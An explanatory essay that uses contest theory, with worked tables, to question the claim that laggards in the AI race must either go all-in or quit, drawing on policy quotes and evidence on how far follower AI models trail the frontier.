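# All-or-Nothing Arguments About Technology Races, and When Partial Investment Is Rational

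## The all-or-nothing argument and what it assumes

In a technology race, companies or countries spend money, talent and time to reach some capability before their rivals do. The leader is the competitor who is ahead or has lower costs, and the laggard is the one who is behind. People who discuss such races, especially the race to build artificial intelligence (AI), often assume that a laggard's only sensible choices are to quit or to commit everything. This all-or-nothing claim rules out partial investment, which means spending something, but less than it would take to match the leader or exhaust one's means.

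Economists study such races as contests, games where players spend resources to win a prize and do not get them back if they lose. All-or-nothing behaviour is right in a contest only under particular conditions, and one can check whether a given race meets them.

### The argument as people make it

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said that the industry should slow its development so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly agreed. The next day, a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. He answered that the United States led China and should keep leading "because whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026) reported the exchange for the Associated Press in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. Nine days later, Trump told the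 United Nations much the same thing. Fox News quoted him as saying "whoever wins super intelligence wins", according to Stan (2026) in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, who found no official transcript and warned that versions of the speech differ.

Taken literally, the slogan is close to a tautology, but it suggests that this one contest settles all the others. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had already put that more bluntly. Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, reported on September 9 Bessent's warning that if China were to win the AI race, "nothing else would matter". Seth (2026), in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, reported that in June he had named China getting ahead as America's "biggest risk" on AI. That ranks coming second above every other danger, including accidents.

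These remarks leave open how long a winner would stay ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI systems able to do AI research might squeeze a decade of progress into a year, and that a lead of a year or two could then decide the military balance. By November 2026 the mechanism was appearing in ordinary news coverage. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, wrote of AI speeding up research and "potentially creating a runaway loop". Such a loop could widen a gap very quickly, but the claim that nobody could ever close it needs a separate argument.

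People draw three different pieces of advice from these ideas. The first is to spend everything and drop whatever slows you down. Kovac (2026), in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, reported that Trump rejected pacing at the United Nations, saying "I'm not going to stifle growth". Pacing means developing more slowly than one could so that safety work keeps up. The second is not to bother, which follows for nearly everyone except the leader. If only the winner gets the prize, and the winner will be somebody with ten times your budget, your money would do more good in hospitals or dividends.

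The last concerns safety. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Thompson (2026) described an argument common in conversations about AI. America must slow down before someone builds a machine that escapes human control; America can't slow down unless China does; China won't; therefore America can't. Thompson was reporting this argument, and went on to question how much the people who use it know about China. The argument depends almost entirely on the second step, that America can't slow down unless China does. A country with a long lead could give up part of it and still be in front, and Trump described such a lead when he said "whoever wins AI wins."

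Few people in office hold the all-or-nothing claim in its pure form. In a television interview that July, Trump said that whoever is "number one" will win the race, but also that "You need some guard rails", though "as little as possible" (IANS, *Trump says US must win AI race*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson asked for "some guardrails, some safety measures" and also did not want to lose the edge over China, as Superville and Tang reported. Both men concede that a country can take some safety measures and still compete, so the dispute is about how much safety to have. Both also speak for the country they believe to be ahead. Other people use what leaders say to infer what a laggard should do, and that inference may well be a bad one.

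### Four premises

Written out, the argument looks like this.

1. Only first place pays. Whoever comes second gets nothing worth having, or nothing that staying out would not have brought as well. (Check: "What is second place worth?")
2. Partial effort buys almost no chance of winning. (Checks: "How much should a laggard spend? Contest models with numbers" and "When small investments are wasted"; for behaviour, "What laggards do in experiments and in industry")
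3. The gap will soon be permanent, so a laggard must close it now or never. (Check: "Can the gap still be closed?")
4. Safety spending costs the race, because whatever goes into caution comes out of speed. (Checks: "Does spending on safety lose the race?" and "When can competitors slow down together?")

Speeches dwell on the first premise, which is vaguer than it sounds. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepted that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asked what it means to lead in AI, on which capabilities, by how much and for how long. Bauschard also asked why a small advantage in models should outweigh manufacturing, energy, engineering talent and alliances. If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh them all, the country that built it might not still control it, so being first might not benefit that country even then.

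Another difficulty is that people have more than one prize in mind. Beall (2025) told a US House of Representatives committee that the country is in two AI races with China. The first is for commercial dominance and an economic, military and geopolitical edge, which Beall treated as familiar great-power competition. Such an edge comes in degrees, and rivals can each hold some of it. Much of the all-or-nothing talk seems urgent because it pictures a race that is settled once somebody builds a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people). A speaker who switches between these two pictures can make losing a market sound like a decisive defeat.

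Premise 2 gets far less attention, though the argument depends on it more. It can be reasonable to spend a moderate sum pursuing a prize that goes entirely to the winner. In a raffle, for example, one ticket holder wins the hamper and the rest get nothing, yet hardly anyone concludes that you must buy either every ticket or none. Getting from "winner takes all" to "all or nothing" requires a further claim about how effort affects the chance of winning.

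Premise 3 is about time, so it gives a laggard a reason to act early but not a reason to act on a vast scale. If the gap is already permanent, spending everything is as futile as spending a little. Anyone who uses the premise to urge action must therefore hold that the gap is becoming permanent but is not permanent yet.

Premise 4 can be true when one competitor restrains itself but false when a common rule binds every competitor. The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argues that the US can do both, but only if Washington gets serious about securing Chinese restraint in return. That condition directly challenges the third step in Thompson's list, the prediction that China won't slow down whatever anyone else does.

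### The terms of a contest

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A player is anyone who makes such a choice, here usually a company or a government. Effort is what the player puts in, measured in money, computing power or researchers' time. The prize is what winning is worth to that player, in the same units. The success function gives each player's probability of winning, based on everyone's effort.

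A raffle has one of the simplest success functions, in which your chance of winning equals your share of the tickets. Suppose the prize is worth 100, tickets cost 1 each, and a rival holds 64. If you buy 16, you hold 16 of the 80 tickets and have a 20% chance of winning.

What should you buy? For a player who gets nothing by losing, the answer comes from one formula:

expected gain = (chance of winning at effort x) × prize − cost of x

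The expected gain is the average result over many runs of the same race. If you buy 16 tickets against a rival with 64, you have a 20% chance of winning 100, so your expected gain is 20 minus the 16 you spent, or 4. Any other number of tickets would give you a lower expected gain, so 16 is your best response, which means the choice with the highest expected gain given what the other players do.

The rival can respond too. If you buy 16 tickets, the rival would do better with 24 than with 64, and you would then want 25. An equilibrium is a set of choices where nobody can gain by changing only their own. In this raffle, the equilibrium is 25 tickets each. Real leaders often have lower costs or a head start, so real equilibria tend to be unequal.

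### Why the usual answer lies in the middle

Raffle tickets have diminishing returns. If other people hold 64 tickets, your first ticket raises your chance of winning by about one and a half percentage points. Your fiftieth adds only half a point, because many of the tickets it competes with are your own. When each extra unit of spending adds less than the last, it makes sense to keep spending until the next unit would no longer be worth more than it costs. That point lies between spending nothing and spending everything, unless even the first unit isn't worth its cost or the money runs out first.

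The right-hand half of this table changes only the success function, so that each unit of effort raises the chance of winning by more than the one before. The numbers are invented. The prize is still 100, the rival's effort stays fixed, and the laggard has 50 units to spend.

| Units spent | Chance of winning, raffle | Expected gain, raffle | Chance of winning, rising returns | Expected gain, rising returns |
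|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 10 | 13.5% | 3.5 | 1% | −9 |
| 16 | 20% | 4 | 3% | −13 |
| 30 | 31.9% | 1.9 | 15% | −15 |
| 40 | 38.5% | −1.5 | 32% | −8 |
| 50 | 43.9% | −6.1 | 60% | 10 |

With rising returns, the laggard should spend all 50 units, but a laggard with only 40 should spend none. The same curve produces both results, and the player's budget determines which one applies. No amount in between can be best, because each unit adds more than the one before it. If the last unit was worth spending, the next is worth more, so the player should continue. If it was not, neither were the earlier ones, and the player would have done better to spend nothing.

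The all-or-nothing claim requires returns that keep rising over the whole range a competitor can afford. A threshold, below which investment achieves little or nothing, produces only part of this pattern. Small sums are wasted, but returns may diminish as usual above the threshold, so the choice is between quitting and investing a specific intermediate amount.

The size of the prize can also be used to argue for spending everything, as Bessent's remark suggests. If the raffle stays the same but the prize rises from 100 to 400, all 50 of the laggard's tickets are worth buying, despite diminishing returns. If winning is worth more than everything else combined, spending everything one has looks reasonable. But with a prize of 400, a laggard who can afford only 10 tickets should still buy all 10, for an expected gain of about 44. So if the size of the prize is a reason for the leader to go all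 in, it is also a reason for the smallest competitor to take part, as long as small efforts give some chance of winning, which is again the question in premise 2.

Quitting can also be the best choice when the success function has an ordinary shape. If the rival had held more than 100 tickets in the original raffle, even the first ticket would have cost more than it was worth, so it would have been right to stay out. The all-or-nothing claim is therefore stronger than advice to quit or to go all in, either of which can be right in a particular case. The claim is that no intermediate sum could be best, and only the shape of the success function can support that.

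### Whether to race and how much to invest

All of this concerns how much to invest, which is a separate question from whether there should be a race at all. People often confuse the two. When the heads of the AI companies called for a slower pace and for regulation, the White House adviser David Sacks replied that the "easiest way not to build superintelligence" was for them to agree not to build it. Amodei had asked about speed, but this remark was about whether to build superintelligence at all. Sacks also said, according to Superville and Tang, that the companies could slow down on their own.

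To decide how much to invest, a player takes the others' choices as given and asks what the next unit would bring. Judging the race itself means comparing overall outcomes for everyone, including any shared hazard, a risk of disaster that one competitor creates and all of them bear. A player can therefore be right to invest in a race it thinks is a mistake, or to stay out of one it thinks is good. In the raffle, two players with 25 tickets each have an even chance and an expected gain of 25. With 5 tickets each, their chances would be the same and their expected gain would be 45. But if one holds 5, the other does best with about 17, so the restraint won't last unless something keeps both players to it. Game theorists describe situations where restraint is hard to sustain as a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on the payoffs.

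Deciding how much to invest involves more than choosing a speed. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, a newsletter on AI research, summarised a paper by the research organisation RAND on American strategy towards superintelligence. RAND advises the government to spend now to keep its options open, because nobody knows how the next phase will go. The recommended spending covers AI safety work, technology for verifying possible agreements, insight into AI systems at home and abroad, and emergency plans. Some of this would help the United States stay ahead, while some would make it easier to slow down, so a budget divided among these items is hard to describe as either quitting or going all in.

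## What is second place worth?

The raffle in the last section gave the loser nothing. Most real losers keep something, and a small change to the formula brings it in. Let W stand for the value of winning and L for the second-place value, which is what a competitor still gets if someone else wins. Then

expected gain = L + (chance of winning at effort x) × (W − L) − cost of x

You get at least L, the value of second place. Trying harder raises your chance of also getting the difference, W − L, which shrinks as second place becomes more valuable.

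Suppose winning is still worth 100 and a rival holds 64 tickets at a price of 1 each. The best number of tickets to buy is √(64 × spread) − 64. If the loser gets nothing, the best number is 16. If second place is worth 19, the spread falls to 81 and the best number is 8. If second place is worth 36, no ticket is worth its price. The same reasoning applies to a leader. In equilibrium, two equal players each buy a number of tickets equal to a quarter of the spread, which is 25 when the loser gets nothing and 15 when the loser gets 40.

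L can also be negative. If the winner would dominate the loser, second place might be worth −100. The spread is then 200, and the best purchase against 64 tickets rises to about 49. Bessent's warning about a Chinese win makes most sense as a claim that losing would be terrible, whatever winning is worth.

### Who receives the second-place value

So far, the loser has received L with or without a ticket. Suppose instead that second place is worth 36 but only ticket holders can receive it. Quitting then brings nothing, while buying a single ticket brings an expected gain of about 36. A second prize can therefore make a small investment rational even when it removes the reason to compete hard.

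One ticket is an extreme case, because real second places come in degrees. A company half a year behind the leader can usually sell more than a company three years behind. When L rises with effort, the best amount to spend is the point where the next unit, which costs 1, brings back exactly 1:

(rise in chance of winning) × (W − L) + (chance of losing) × (rise in L) = 1

The first term is the return on competing for first place, and the second is the return on being a better runner-up. For a laggard who will almost certainly lose, the second term accounts for most of the return, so how quickly the runner-up's share grows with spending should matter more to it than the size of the grand prize.

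Only those who take part in a race gain market share, experienced staff and the ability to copy a rival's methods. Everyone, including those who quit, benefits from cheaper goods and published knowledge, so these benefits lower the reward for going all in without giving anyone a reason to stay in the race. A winner who dominates the world would also dominate those who quit, so fear of domination is a reason to take part only if taking part makes it less likely or less bad.

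### Scientists beaten to publication

Scientists commonly believe that the first team to publish a discovery gets nearly all the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how much credit the second team gets. They studied structural biology, the field that works out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals in this field require researchers to upload their results to a shared database before publication, and the database hides each entry until the paper is about to appear, usually two to six months later. If two teams upload the same structure while both entries are hidden, each has finished the work without seeing the other's result, and the team whose entry becomes public first wins.

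Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017. The losing paper was 2.6% less likely to be published and nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the ten top journals. It received 21% fewer citations, which left it with 44% of the two papers' total. Better teams might have won more often, since the winners weren't randomly assigned, but Hill and Stein found the outcomes hard to predict and adjusted for the differences they could observe.

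Scientists on the losing teams also received 20% fewer citations for their later work, and novices received 34% fewer. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65% of the pair's citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%. Second place is evidently worth more to competitors who are already well known.

The 822 scientists Hill and Stein surveyed expected much worse, predicting on average that a beaten paper would get 59% fewer citations than the winner. They put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27%, while the records showed about 3%. In a raffle between equals, spending rises in proportion to the gap between first and second prize, so people who overestimate that gap nearly threefold will spend nearly three times too much. In a companion study, Hill and Stein found that competition to publish first leads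 scientists to rush and do poorer work. Underestimating the value of second place can reduce safety spending in the same way.

Nearly all of this second-place value went to teams that had taken part. A team that had quit would have had no paper to cite, though it could have read the winner's. Teams beaten earlier, after their first experiments but before they had uploaded anything, could still change course. They took 1.4 years longer than teams beaten at the last moment, added further structures and more analysis of what the protein does, and often used the winner's structure to help solve their own. They needed their own data and skills to use a rival's success this way.

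A second paper has some value because it confirms the first, but a second-best army may have no comparable use, so Hill and Stein's numbers don't carry over to AI. Their survey does give a reason to be cautious about competitors' claims about how much losing would hurt them, since the scientists surveyed knew their field well and still badly misjudged the harm.

### What followers in AI have kept

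A follower's share depends partly on how far behind it is. Much of the evidence concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, unlike closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. Epoch AI, a research group, combines more than 50 tests into one index and uses it to estimate how long ago the best closed model was no better than today's best open one. Its later measurements, listed in *Open-weight models*, cover particular skills. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), both government bodies, run their own tests. DeepSeek and GLM are Chinese open-weight models.

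| Evaluator | Follower and skill | Months behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models overall, January to May 2026 | 4 on average; 6 by a stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro overall, April 2026 | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 overall, June 2026 | About 6 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 in cyber tasks, June 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models in visual reasoning, September 2026 | About 7 |
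| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 in cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

Whether the gap is growing or shrinking is less clear than its size. Epoch AI's overall lag has grown a little from its average of three months up to October 2025, while AISI's cyber figure has shrunk from an earlier 6 to 10 months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that Chinese models could slip as much as nine months behind. The true gap may also be larger than the table shows. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't practise on, and that closed labs don't always release their best models.

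Scores can make the same gap look tiny. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at around 3%, the lowest on record. Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points is about 5% of the leading model's score, yet it represents four months of progress. Stanford HAI (2026), a research institute, reported March 2026 ratings from a public voting site that ranged from 1,503 for Anthropic to 1,424 for DeepSeek. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time. A customer with ordinary questions might not notice the difference, but someone trying to break into a defended computer network might.

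The top-ranked model changes often. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models led it between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. By its scores, the top model changed six times between October 2025 and April 2026, and most of those changes replaced one OpenAI model with another. Google took the lead in November 2025 and lost it to OpenAI 23 days later, by a margin well within the measurement error. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within a third of a point of the top. The leading companies have therefore stayed very close together, but one company overtook another less often than the count of seventeen models suggests.

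Being close behind also brings customers. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) described the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with dozens of Chinese companies building competitive models behind them. The phone maker Xiaomi released its first models in 2025, and within a year they handled nearly a fifth of all the text passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models. Meituan, a food-delivery company, entered in June 2026 and reached the marketplace's top three that month. Xiaomi's share of the money spent there is probably much smaller than its share of the text, because developers can switch models easily and many of them look for a low price. A follower's revenue may also be too small to cover the cost of staying close.

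These figures weaken the case for going all in, but not all of them favour partial investment. A hospital or government that has never trained a model can download one that is a few months old. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card match the frontier within a year. Those who quit the race benefit from these models too, so a laggard needs to justify taking part by what a download can't supply, such as sales, engineers who know how to build the next model, or a field in which it can lead. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, doesn't lead in general-purpose models but makes one of the most capable video generators.

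### Why a small lead might become permanent

All these lags date from a time when people still directed AI research. Suppose two laboratories are four months apart, and AI in the leading one then speeds up research tenfold, as Aschenbrenner's forecast of a decade's progress in a year implies. By the time the follower reaches the same point, the leader has made progress that would previously have taken forty months. The lag is still four months, but the gap in ability is ten times as large. Second place could therefore lose most of its value very suddenly, even after a steady record of short lags.

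The leader could widen the gap further by keeping its best models to itself. Followers save effort through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers, and they can't distil a model they can't access. Ahmed listed a crackdown on distillation and export controls among the pressures on Chinese laboratories.

Economic growth could add to the advantage. Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, argued that if China were first to develop AI that transforms the economy, the gap between its output and America's could widen exponentially. They cited the Second World War, in which the Allies' much greater industrial capacity overwhelmed Axis powers that had begun with better equipment and tactics. A country that pulled far enough ahead could outbuild everyone else before they caught up.

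How much a permanent lead matters depends on the speed of growth. Suppose one of two equal economies starts growing at 30% a year, and the other does the same a year later. From then on, the leader stays 30% larger. The gap in dollars keeps widening, but the follower remains about three-quarters the leader's size, and a country that large is hardly helpless. If output grew tenfold in a year, the same delay would leave the leader ten times larger. A permanent lead becomes decisive if growth is extremely fast compared with the lag, or if the leader uses its head start to stop the follower's growth from ever accelerating.

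Prasad and Welch described AI as an indefinite race with no finishing line, like the naval competition between Britain and Germany before the First World War, in which a country that falls behind can recover later. They feared that even a brief period behind could tempt China's leaders into a war over Taiwan. That is an argument for staying ahead year after year, which requires money every year and so is hard to reconcile with a single all-out effort.

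### Doubts about a decisive advantage

A race is purely all-or-nothing only if the winner gains what Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take complete control of the world. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the first country to build AGI, meaning AI at least as capable as the best people at every kind of mental work, would gain one. Progress may be more continuous than people who favour racing seem to assume. They seem to imagine a single step in capability that defeats everyone one step below, but a country at level 30 might be able to dominate rivals at level 15 but not those at level 29.

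If so, the leader needs a wide gap, but diminishing returns to computing power and data make advancing the frontier harder than catching up with it. Rivals can also narrow the gap by distilling the leader's models or stealing them. AI companies are generally thought to reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means being able to hold off the most determined attacks by powerful states. Rivals who expect to lose everything might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

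Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that none of this is conclusive, since AI could find better training methods or make theft much harder. Their points also have different implications for whether to take part. A stolen model is worth most to people who can run and improve it, so theft benefits a laggard that has kept a capable team, whereas missiles work equally well for a country that never trained a model.

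One reply to the prospect of runaway progress is that the faster AI improves, the more likely it is that nobody controls the result, in which case no country gains a decisive advantage. That is a good reason to value first place less, but it doesn't make second place worth more, because the runner-up suffers the same disaster.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise the choice between racing and holding back in a table of payoffs, meant only as a rough ranking. They first set the payoff for racing against a rival who holds back at 4, then lower it to 3, the same as for mutual restraint. Each side gets 1 if both race. The side that holds back while the other races gets 0 both before and after this change, but if the winner can't dominate, the loser presumably keeps something. Racing is still the better reply to a rival who races if the loser gets 0, but if the loser's payoff is above 1, holding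 back becomes the better choice even against a rival who is certain to race, a case on which they take no position.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) does let this number vary. In its model of two states racing towards superintelligence, the winner's advantage runs from 0 to 1, and a loser that avoids disaster gets the rest, so an advantage of 0.7 leaves the loser 0.3. The smaller the advantage, the more readily both states find a pause worthwhile.

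Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies general-purpose technologies such as electricity, has a different reason for doubt. These technologies change a whole economy once people find uses for them. On his account, a country gains power from them mainly through diffusion, their spread through its factories, offices and schools, and less from inventing them first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Ding and Allan Dafoe, drawing on the history of such technologies, think it rather unlikely that advances in AI will quickly lead to military dominance. If they are right, the country with the second-best models could gain more from AI than the country with the best. Bauschard imagines a case in which the United States has the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems, but China uses AI in more of its vehicles and hospitals.

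New technologies have spread slowly because people had to redesign their work around them. AI that could do the redesigning might spread much faster, which would make the inventor's head start more valuable. Prasad and Welch argued that the United States must stay in front, and pointed readers to Ding's work on growth and national power. The two views are compatible if the country that invents the technology is also the first to use it widely, but Ding's argument gives no reason to assume this. On present evidence, a close follower in AI keeps a good deal of the benefit. Nobody knows whether that would still be true if research were automated, so a laggard should treat the value of second place as substantial now but liable to fall.

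### Mistaking a large prize for an indivisible one

The size of a prize, W, has little to do with how much of it the loser can get, L. Several companies can divide a market worth trillions of dollars, while only one can win a small contract with a single supplier. People in these debates often mistake a large prize for an indivisible one. When they argue that second place is worthless because AI will transform medicine, industry and war, they give evidence that W is large but not that L is small.

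One way to catch the error is to ask what event would leave the runner-up with nothing, and what would stop it from reaching the same capability a few months later. Someone who says "Whoever wins AI wins" has answered neither question. Amodei does better on the first in an essay that Bauschard quotes, where he warns that Chinese projects with a lead in AI could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. The runner-up could lose everything that way, but the warning leaves open what would stop it from building the same drones a few months later.

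## How much should a laggard spend? Contest models with numbers

In the raffle, a competitor's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Many races are harder than that on whoever tries less, and some are easier. Economists usually describe the difference with a formula that the economist Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980 to study lobbyists competing for government favours. If the laggard puts in effort x and the leader puts in effort y, then

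laggard's chance of winning = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

The number r measures how decisive the contest is, meaning how strongly a small advantage in effort raises the chance of winning. When r is 1, the contest works like a raffle, and a competitor who puts in twice its rival's effort has odds of 2 to 1. Those odds rise to 4 to 1 when r is 2 and 32 to 1 when r is 5. When r is 0, effort makes no difference.

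People sometimes change r on purpose. In 2000, for example, the International Table Tennis Federation cut its games from 21 points to 11. A better player is less certain to win a shorter game, and Wang (2010), in *Punishment and Accuracy Level in Contests*, suggests that one aim was to give teams other than China's a reason to try harder.

Only the ratio of efforts matters in Tullock's formula, so 5 units against 10 give the same chance of winning as 50 against 100. The formula leaves out any fixed threshold, such as a minimum amount of computing power, that a competitor must reach before its effort counts.

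### A laggard with three times the leader's costs

Suppose winning is worth 100 to either competitor and the loser gets nothing. Each unit of effort costs the leader 1 and the laggard 3, perhaps because export controls make the laggard's chips more expensive. Effort means the work done, such as the computation for a training run, and cost means the money spent on it.

Start with r at 1. One more unit of effort raises the laggard's chance of winning by about y/(x + y)². The laggard should keep adding effort until that increase, multiplied by the prize of 100, has fallen to the unit cost of 3. Rearranging gives its best response:

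x = √(100y/3) − y

The same reasoning gives the leader's best response, y = √(100x) − x. Both equations hold only if the leader puts in 18.75 units and the laggard 6.25. The table shows how the laggard would do with other amounts if the leader stayed at 18.75.

| Laggard's effort | Cost | Chance of winning | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 13.8% | 4.8 |
| 6.25 | 18.75 | 25% | 6.25 |
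| 10 | 30 | 34.8% | 4.8 |
| 14.6 | 43.75 | 43.75% | 0 |
| 18.75 | 56.25 | 50% | −6.25 |

The laggard does best with a third of the leader's effort. Matching the leader would cost 56.25 for an even chance of winning 100, which is worth only 50, so quitting would be better than matching. But any effort up to 14.6 units is better than quitting. The all-or-nothing claim therefore rules out every profitable option.

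In cash, though, the two competitors spend the same amount, 18.75 each. The laggard gets less computing power for its money, so it would seem to be matching the leader if we compared budgets but hardly trying if we compared computing power.

The size of the prize matters less here than in the first section, where the rival's tickets stayed fixed. If winning is worth 400 to both sides, both put in four times as much effort, and the laggard still wins a quarter of the time. Unless someone's budget runs out, raising the stakes for both sides makes them spend more but doesn't make partial investment any less sensible.

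A change in relative costs does alter the balance between the two sides' efforts. If the leader's unit cost falls from 1 to 0.5, the leader puts in 24.5 units and the laggard cuts back from 6.25 to 4.1. Economists call this cutback the discouragement effect. If instead the laggard's unit cost falls from 3 to 2, both put in more, 22.2 units for the leader and 11.1 for the laggard, so helping a laggard can also speed up the leader.

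This assumes that the two competitors choose at the same time. A leader that could publicly commit first would do better with 33.3 units than with 18.75. Against 33.3, the laggard's first unit of effort is worth no more than the 3 it costs, so the laggard stays out and the leader keeps 66.7 instead of 56.25. A government that announces an enormous data-centre programme may be trying to do this. It works only if rivals believe that the government will spend the money even after they have left, when it would gain by cutting back.

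### When the best response jumps to zero

As r rises above 1, small efforts become poor value. At an r of 1.25, the leader puts in about 20 units. A single unit from the laggard would cost 3 and give it a chance of about 2.3%, which is worth 2.3. The laggard's best choice is 6.7 units, for a 20% chance, but it gains almost nothing after paying for them. If r rises any further, the laggard would lose money at any positive effort, so its best response drops from about 6.7 units to zero.

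A short calculation shows where the jump comes. Write p for the laggard's chance of winning. At its best positive effort, the laggard's total cost is r × p × (1 − p) × 100, while its expected winnings are p × 100. The winnings cover the cost only if

p ≥ (r − 1)/r

This minimum appears in a proof in *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024). At an r of 1.25, competing isn't worthwhile with less than a 20% chance of winning. The minimum rises to 33% at an r of 1.5 and 50% at 2. If r is above 2, every competitor would need a better than even chance, which is impossible, so no set of fixed efforts can be an equilibrium.

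Wang calculates exactly where steady participation ends for two competitors with different costs. If c is the laggard's unit cost divided by the leader's, the laggard participates steadily only until r reaches the value that solves c^r = 1/(r − 1). That value is about 1.38 when the laggard's costs are twice the leader's, about 1.25 when they are three times as high, and about 1.13 when they are six times as high. If r is 1 or less, the laggard always has some positive effort worth making, however high its costs, but that effort may be trivial. A laggard with a hundred times the leader's costs would spend about 1 for a 1% chance of winning, and even a very small fixed cost of entry would deter it.

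With r above 1, Tullock's formula gives the rising returns that the all-or-nothing claim depends on, but only until the chance of winning reaches (r − 1)/(2r). That is 25% when r is 2, and it stays below 50% however large r becomes. A laggard with enough money will pass that point, so its best effort is either zero or some specific amount.

The result is different for laggards with small budgets. Suppose r is 2 and the leader's effort is fixed at 10. A laggard with a unit cost of 3 and plenty of money would do best with about 14.5 units. At the same unit cost, a laggard that can afford only 5 units should use them all, for an expected gain of 5, and one that can afford only 3 should quit. The all-or-nothing claim is correct for the two poorer laggards, but only because their budgets are small and the contest is decisive.

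### Staying in some of the time

Once r passes 1.25, the laggard in this example enters only some of the time in equilibrium, and the leader can't tell in advance when. If the laggard left for good, the leader could cut its effort to almost nothing, and then even a small sum would give the laggard an excellent chance of winning. The leader therefore has to guard against the laggard's return.

The next table shows the example under a range of contests, from one in which luck matters a lot to one in which the highest effort always wins. The figures for r up to 2 come from Wang's formulas.

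| Decisiveness r | How often the laggard enters | Its effort when it enters | Leader's effort | Laggard's overall chance of winning | Laggard's expected gain | Leader's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Always | 3.9 | 11.6 | 36.6% | 25 | 51.8 |
| 1 | Always | 6.25 | 18.75 | 25% | 6.25 | 56.25 |
| 1.2 | Always | 6.7 | 20 | 21.1% | 1.1 | 58.9 |
| 1.5 | 53% of the time | 11.1 | 17.6 | 17.6% | 0 | 64.7 |
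| 2 | 33% of the time | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7% | 0 | 66.7 |
| Highest effort always wins | 33% of the time | 16.7 on average | 16.7 on average | 16.7% | 0 | 66.7 |

As the exponent rises from 1.25 to 2, the laggard enters less often but spends more each time it does. At exactly 2, it either stays out or matches the leader's 16.7 units, which costs it 50, half the value of the prize, for an even chance of winning. This is the closest Tullock's contest comes to the all-or-nothing claim, but "all" here means only matching the leader, and the laggard expects to gain no more from doing so than from staying out.

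The probabilities make more sense as the leader's uncertainty about whether a particular laggard will take part, or as the share of many similar laggards that do, because companies don't decide at random whether to build a model. Wang could not rule out other equilibria once r passed the breaking point, but *On the uniqueness of the mixed equilibrium in the Tullock contest* (2024) later proved that the two-player contest has exactly one equilibrium in randomised strategies.

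Real rivals may also compete on several fronts at once, such as chips, models and customers. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) gives conditions that guarantee a steady equilibrium in such a contest, whatever the rivals' relative costs and however the organiser divides the prize. The more fronts there are, the lower decisiveness must be for the guarantee to hold. Steady partial investment may therefore be more fragile than the single contest suggests, though a guarantee that covers all relative costs and prize divisions is bound to be strict.

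How decisive a spending lead is in AI development depends on the prize. If the prize is sales, a company that puts in a third of the leader's effort might well get more than a token share, because customers choose different models for price, language or habit. If the prize is being first to a particular capability, extra resources probably help more than they do with sales, but a company with a smaller budget can still win through a lucky idea.

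### The all-pay auction

As r rises without limit, the competitor who puts in the most effort becomes certain to win. Economists call this an all-pay auction, because the highest bidder wins but the losers pay their bids too. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) lists research races, political campaigns and contests for promotion among its applications, and credits Arye Hillman and John Riley with the solution for unequal competitors.

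The laggard pays 3 per unit for a prize worth 100, so it could never sensibly put in more than 33.3 units. Suppose the leader planned to put in 20. The laggard could put in slightly more, pay about 60 and win 100. The leader would then go a little higher, and the laggard higher still, until the leader reached 33.3 and the laggard gave up. But then the leader would want to spend less, which would bring the laggard back in, so neither can settle on a predictable amount.

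In the equilibrium, the leader picks an effort at random between 0 and 33.3, with every amount equally likely. The laggard stays out two times in three, and otherwise picks at random from the same range. One can check this with simple arithmetic:

- If the laggard puts in x units, it beats the leader with probability x/33.3, so its expected winnings are 3x. Its cost is also 3x, and it gains nothing on average.
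- If the leader puts in x units, it wins whenever the laggard stays out, and some of the other times too. Its chance is two-thirds plus x/100, so its expected winnings are 66.7 + x. After paying x, it keeps 66.7.

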